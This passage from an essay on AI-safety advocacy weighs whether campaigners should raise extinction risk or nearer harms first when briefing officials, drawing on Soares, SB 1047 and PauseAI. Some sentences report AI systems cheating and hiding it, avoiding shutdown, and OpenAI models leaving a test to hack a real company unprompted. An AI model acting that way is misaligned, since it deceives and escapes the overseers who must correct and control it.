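Campaigners can also be direct about the people who build AI. Geoffrey Miller, another reader, wanted campaigners to call AI companies' leaders and employees evil, arguing that normal people denounce anyone who endangers their children. An OpenAI safety researcher who had preordered Soares's book replied that the ensuing comparisons with Nazis made him not want to talk to the people making them. An Anthropic employee thought that anyone who met the people accused would find the accusation disingenuous. That is a practical problem in government, because many ministers have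 met these people.

### What opened minds in Washington?

Buck thought American officials had become more receptive almost entirely because AI had improved. Soares accepted that this had some effect but gave three reasons for thinking that Buck exaggerated it:

- Congressional staff had already received him well in the summer of 2023, which was partly why he proposed writing the book.
- Experiments in which AI systems cheated and hid it, or avoided being shut down, had impressed officials at least as much as greater abilities had.
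- Somebody had to show officials those experiments, and he suspected that blunt people had changed more minds than cautious ones.

The summer of 2023 came after ChatGPT and the extinction statement, so a good reception then could have been due to better AI, bolder speech or both. His point about experiments is stronger, but it supports showing officials evidence, which an adviser can do whether or not she mentions extinction.

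Events since the exchange mostly support Buck. JD Vance became alarmed in April 2026 because of what new models could do. Still, people who spoke boldly may have influenced how officials interpreted such models. A minister who has never heard of loss of control could see the Hugging Face incident as just another hack.

One of Soares's supporters said campaigners can fail by speaking boldly and losing the argument, or by speaking so cautiously that the argument never takes place. Boldness makes the argument more likely to happen, but also makes campaigners more likely to lose it. Most officials now know that some experts fear extinction, so an adviser in late 2026 has less reason than Soares had when he wrote to worry that the argument will never take place.

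### Should SB 1047 have named extinction?

In 2024, Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a California bill on the largest AI models. Soares says the bill more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports, though it would also have required them to be able to shut down their models. Some of his friends were helping to draft it, and he advised them to say explicitly that AI threatened humanity with extinction and to write rules strong enough to prevent that.

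After the veto, one of the drafters told Soares that his advice had been dead wrong, because the bill had been slightly too controversial and a weaker one might have survived. Soares drew the opposite lesson. He cited Senator Ted Cruz, who said that regulation would set America behind China, and Vance, who said that it would entrench the leading companies. Soares thought both men saw an attempt to regulate a normal industry, because people who expected the end of the world would ask for more than an annual report.

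Buck asked who would have changed sides to support a stronger bill. AI companies and investors had lobbied against the bill, and he thought they had probably persuaded Newsom. Soares said he had wanted a different bill that described a danger recognised by scientists and industry leaders and dealt with it directly. He recalled warning at the time that such a bill would be less likely to pass but would improve public debate, though he admitted that hindsight might be affecting his memory.

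They therefore disagreed more about what the bill was for than about California's legislature. Buck thought SB 1047 was worth passing because it would have reduced the risk of an AI takeover. Soares thought its effect on the debate had been somewhere between neutral and quite bad, because it gave the impression that annual reports could solve the problem and that serious people didn't mention extinction.

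Two later events offer a little evidence. In 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, a milder law that makes leading developers publish how they manage catastrophic risks and report serious incidents. This supports the drafter's view that a weaker bill could pass, although AI had advanced and the politics had changed in the meantime. In September 2026 Cruz dismissed explicit warnings of extinction as self-interested, which suggests that he had reasons to oppose regulation besides not having been told what was at stake. But those warnings came from AI companies and people who had worked for them, so a bill presented by independent scientists might have fared better with him.

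### The case for starting near

The simplest argument for starting with nearer risks is that more people will listen. Extinction came last in both message tests described earlier, while Spotlight PA (2026) reports that more than 800 groups in 49 American states are fighting about 1,500 planned data centres. Another reader of Soares's essay, a biomedicine graduate, predicted that an opening about machines dismantling the planet would get blank stares. He thought people who first heard about jobs, deepfakes and concentrated power might then be ready to discuss extinction.

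Laws can also be broadened after they pass. In Britain, anger over the death of Molly Russell, a teenager who had been shown harmful material on social media, helped to produce the Online Safety Act. The government has since extended it to AI chatbots. On this model, supporters of a law don't need to fear extinction. Compulsory tests and incident reports could reduce both fraud and loss of control, so people could defend them out of anger about fraud alone.

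Beginning with nearer risks works only when the remedy for the nearer problem also helps with the larger one. A town that stops a data centre has protected its water, but the company can build elsewhere. In cases like this, the strategy depends on whether the people who join the campaign come to care about more than the local issue.

### Do people who join over jobs or data centres come to fear extinction?

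The PauseAI organiser, who also replied to Soares, used to expect that people who joined over copyright or jobs would come to worry about extinction too, just as people who give up meat for environmental reasons often come to accept the moral arguments. But recruiting them was harder than expected. The organisers of Artists Against Generative AI, a Facebook group with 80,000 members, agreed to share PauseAI's material, but nobody responded. Media campaigns about copyright got little attention. The organiser now wants the threat of extinction "front-and-centre" in everything PauseAI does.

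This is evidence about recruitment rather than conversion, because if hardly any artists joined, PauseAI could not learn what they would have believed a year later. An artist who is angry about copyright also has more obvious groups to join than one whose main aim is to halt the most advanced AI. The organiser has kept one part of the old approach. When PauseAI protested that Google DeepMind had broken a safety promise, the complaint was about the present, but the signs and speeches presented extinction as a major reason to care.

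A founder of PauseAI's Australian branch estimates that about half of its recruits are much less interested in extinction than in other complaints about AI. Their joining shows that they are willing to work alongside people who fear extinction, but not that they have come to share the fear.

The London march of February 2026 had a similar mixture. According to Transformer, PauseAI's chief executive, Maxime Fournes, told the crowd, "We've all arrived at the same conclusion: slow down." He listed safety, labour, democracy and art among the marchers' different concerns. In Extinction Rebellion UK's *MARCH AGAINST THE MACHINES* (2026), a volunteer who says she marched as a mother and a creative worker wrote, "We were asking for a pause." She had adopted PauseAI's demand, which someone can do without sharing its main reason for it.

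PauseAI later wrote that people who had come because of present harms decided in favour of a pause at the assembly that followed. Someone who was there remembered people sitting at tables of about eight and listing their worries, but as far as this person could tell, nobody had changed their mind. The organisers had settled on the demand for a pause before the march began.

There are also some signs that campaigners who start from nearer concerns are making room for larger ones. Frieda Lurken, a climate campaigner who co-founded Extinction Rebellion and now helps to run the campaign Pull the Plug, told Transformer that people could discuss AI's present effects together with "less likely but very serious scenarios".

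Food & Water Watch, an American environmental group, has widened its demands. Its *Environmental Group Calls for Nationwide Moratorium on All New Data Centers* (2025) based the case on water, energy and cost. A year later, Schlosberg and Jones (2026), in *It's Time to Slam the Brakes on Advanced AI*, argued on the group's website for slowing the technology itself, which they called a huge threat to the economy, democracy and the planet. An environmental group that warns of a threat to the planet may well mean the climate, so this shows a larger demand more clearly than it shows a fear of extinction.

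People who start with data centres can also move on to a larger concern other than extinction. Schneier on Security's *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important* (2026) calls opposition to them "just a starting point" and recommends limiting the power of technology companies next. It describes concentrated wealth and power as society's greatest existential risk. Some opponents of AI reject extinction warnings because they distrust the companies. Jacobin's *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026) reports that many on the left call such warnings "criti-hype", criticism that exaggerates AI's power and so helps the industry, although Bernie Sanders has given them himself. Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* doubts that groups who see the threat so differently can form an effective coalition. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* likewise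 found little cohesion among striking writers, opponents of data centres and researchers who study extreme risks.

Spotlight PA reports that some people at data-centre protests have existential fears about AI, but they may have had them before they came. The best experimental hint that a nearer topic can lead to concern about existential risk is Social Change Lab's finding about AI in warfare, but that topic is a special case because it already involves machines that kill people.

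Campaigners who begin with a nearer risk may not need to persuade many of their supporters to worry about extinction. Suppose a campaign about data centres attracts ten times as many people as one about extinction, whose members all fear extinction. The larger campaign will contain as many people with that fear if only one in ten of its members shares it. The difficulty is that the others may leave once the data centre is cancelled, or turn the campaign towards other goals. Leicht warns in *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement* that safety advocates who try to build a popular movement are summoning forces they can't control.

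People who fear extinction but begin with nearer risks also have to believe what they say about those risks. Understanding AI agrees with safety advocates who think that fears about data centres' water use are greatly exaggerated. The blogger Andy Masley sees the anger over data centres as a good opportunity to get people to think about AI, but he warns safety advocates against exploiting it with misleading statistics. An adviser who cites a misleading statistic about water to get a hearing on extinction could lose her credibility on both.

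Current evidence suggests that people who join a campaign over nearer harms often come to support a demand shared by those who fear extinction, but only sometimes come to fear extinction themselves. A campaign could learn more by asking recruits about extinction when they join and again a year later, and asking similar people who never joined the same questions.

### Choosing an order is different from hiding a view

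Soares's objections apply mostly to advisers who open with hacking and never mention that they are even more worried about extinction, rather than to those who say so two minutes later. An adviser who leaves it out may make arguments that don't support her request well, and the minister may offer a remedy that doesn't address her main worry. If his staff discover that she signed the 2023 statement, she will also have to explain why she didn't mention extinction.

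The first adviser avoids most of this. The objection that time is short is a good reason not to spend three years on deepfakes before mentioning superintelligence, but a delay of two minutes hardly matters.

Someone can leave extinction out of a briefing without concealing anything. A government tester who presents results on hacking doesn't have to tell the minister her views on extinction, and many people who warn about fraud are worried about fraud itself. A reasonable test is whether the minister would understand her request differently if he knew what she had left out. He would if she wants a testing law mainly because she fears extinction, since he might reasonably want to know whether she will ask for a ban next year.

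### One briefing, three openings

Suppose an adviser wants a British minister to support compulsory independent tests of the most powerful AI models before release. The adviser fears extinction and puts the chance at about 5% this century. She and her personal estimates are invented, but the events she cites are real.

If she begins with extinction, she might say:

> "Minister, I think AI could kill everyone. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have signed a statement warning of extinction. Companies are trying to build machines that can outthink us at almost everything, and nobody knows how to keep them under control. I'd like a law that makes companies submit their most powerful models to independent tests before release."

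If she talks only about near-term risks:

> "Minister, in April the AI Security Institute reported that an AI model had completed a simulated attack on a company network in three attempts out of ten. Nobody was defending that network, but some real ones aren't much better defended. I think there's about a 70% chance that an AI-driven attack will interrupt a hospital or council service in Britain by the end of next year. I'd like a law that makes companies submit their most powerful models to independent tests before release."

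If she uses near-term evidence to introduce her larger concern:

> "Minister, in July some of OpenAI's models got out of a test and hacked into another company. OpenAI was testing their hacking skills and had relaxed their safeguards, but nobody told them to attack a real company. OpenAI stopped them. I worry most about a far more capable system that nobody can stop, because I think that could end in human extinction. I'd put the chance at about 5% this century. That's a personal judgement, and well-informed people give figures ten times higher and ten times lower. I'm asking for a law that makes companies submit their most powerful models to independent tests before release, and you don't have to agree with me about extinction to want that."

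The minister's staff could check the claims as follows:

| Claim | Opening | Source | Confidence | What would disprove it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three company heads signed a warning about extinction | Extinction first | The 2023 statement's list of signatories | Certain | Proof that one of them had not signed |
| Nobody knows how to control superintelligence | Extinction first | The adviser's reading of the research | High | A method of control that outside experts repeatedly fail to break as AI improves |
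| AI could kill everyone | Extinction first; near-term evidence, then extinction | The adviser's judgement | Not stated in one; about 5% this century in the other | No single event, though a reliable method of control should lower the estimate |
| A model completed a simulated attack in three attempts out of ten | Near-term only | AI Security Institute | Certain about the test, much less so about defended networks | An error in the institute's records |
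| An AI-driven attack will interrupt a British hospital or council service | Near-term only | The adviser's judgement | About 70% | No such attack by the end of 2027, though one miss would not show that 70% was wrong |
| OpenAI's models attacked a real company without instructions | Near-term evidence, then extinction | OpenAI | High | Logs showing that a person directed the attack |
| Independent tests would catch dangerous models | Assumed in all three | The adviser's judgement | Moderate | A model that passes and then does what the testers were looking for |

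The extinction opening is the shortest and makes her motive unmistakable to the minister. But he will probably ask "How so?" straight away, and she will have used her opening to cite names instead of evidence. It also invites Soares's own objection to SB 1047, because a testing law sounds like a small response to the death of everyone, and Soares would want her to ask for more.

Opening with the near-term risk gives the minister a prediction he can check within about a year. This would be perfectly honest if the adviser feared only hacking, but it leaves out her main reason for wanting the law. The minister may decide that better-protected hospitals would solve the problem, and she would then have to accept his answer or reveal that she had a different concern.

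The combined opening takes longer and gives the minister more to misremember. His private secretary could reduce it to "thinks AI will kill us all", as the CBS headline dropped the conditions from Evan Hubinger's estimate. It still looks like the best of the three for most ministers, because the minister gets evidence he can check, learns her real reason for coming, and can agree to the law without accepting her 5%. Engagious's focus groups on the Hugging Face incident offer a little support for it, but nobody has tested the three openings against one another on officials.

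### A minister, a backbencher and a technical civil servant

A minister has to defend a decision to colleagues who weren't at the meeting, so he needs evidence he can repeat and a request whose cost he can estimate. The combined opening suits him unless he has already raised extinction himself, as Kanishka Narayan has. In that case, starting with hacking would repeat the mistake of the guests at Soares's dinner. An adviser who isn't sure where to start can ask the minister what worries him about AI and begin there.

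Someone who fears extinction can usually raise it sooner with a backbencher. He can ask a question in Parliament or sign a statement, as ControlAI's supporters have done, without having to find any money. He may want to know why his constituents should care. If they are fighting a data centre, she can talk about that first, as long as she doesn't pretend to share a worry about its water use that she thinks is exaggerated.

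When she briefs a technical civil servant, she should spend less time on the introduction and start with how the testers ran the experiment, what they left out and how far the result applies to real networks. She should still mention her fear of extinction, because it affects which tests she will recommend. Someone worried about criminals would measure how well a model can hack, while someone worried about loss of control would also check whether it stops when told to. She can put her 5% estimate in writing, list the conditions that would have to hold for AI to escape human control, and say which of them current systems already meet. A civil servant who thinks 5% is absurd can then tell her which condition he doubts.
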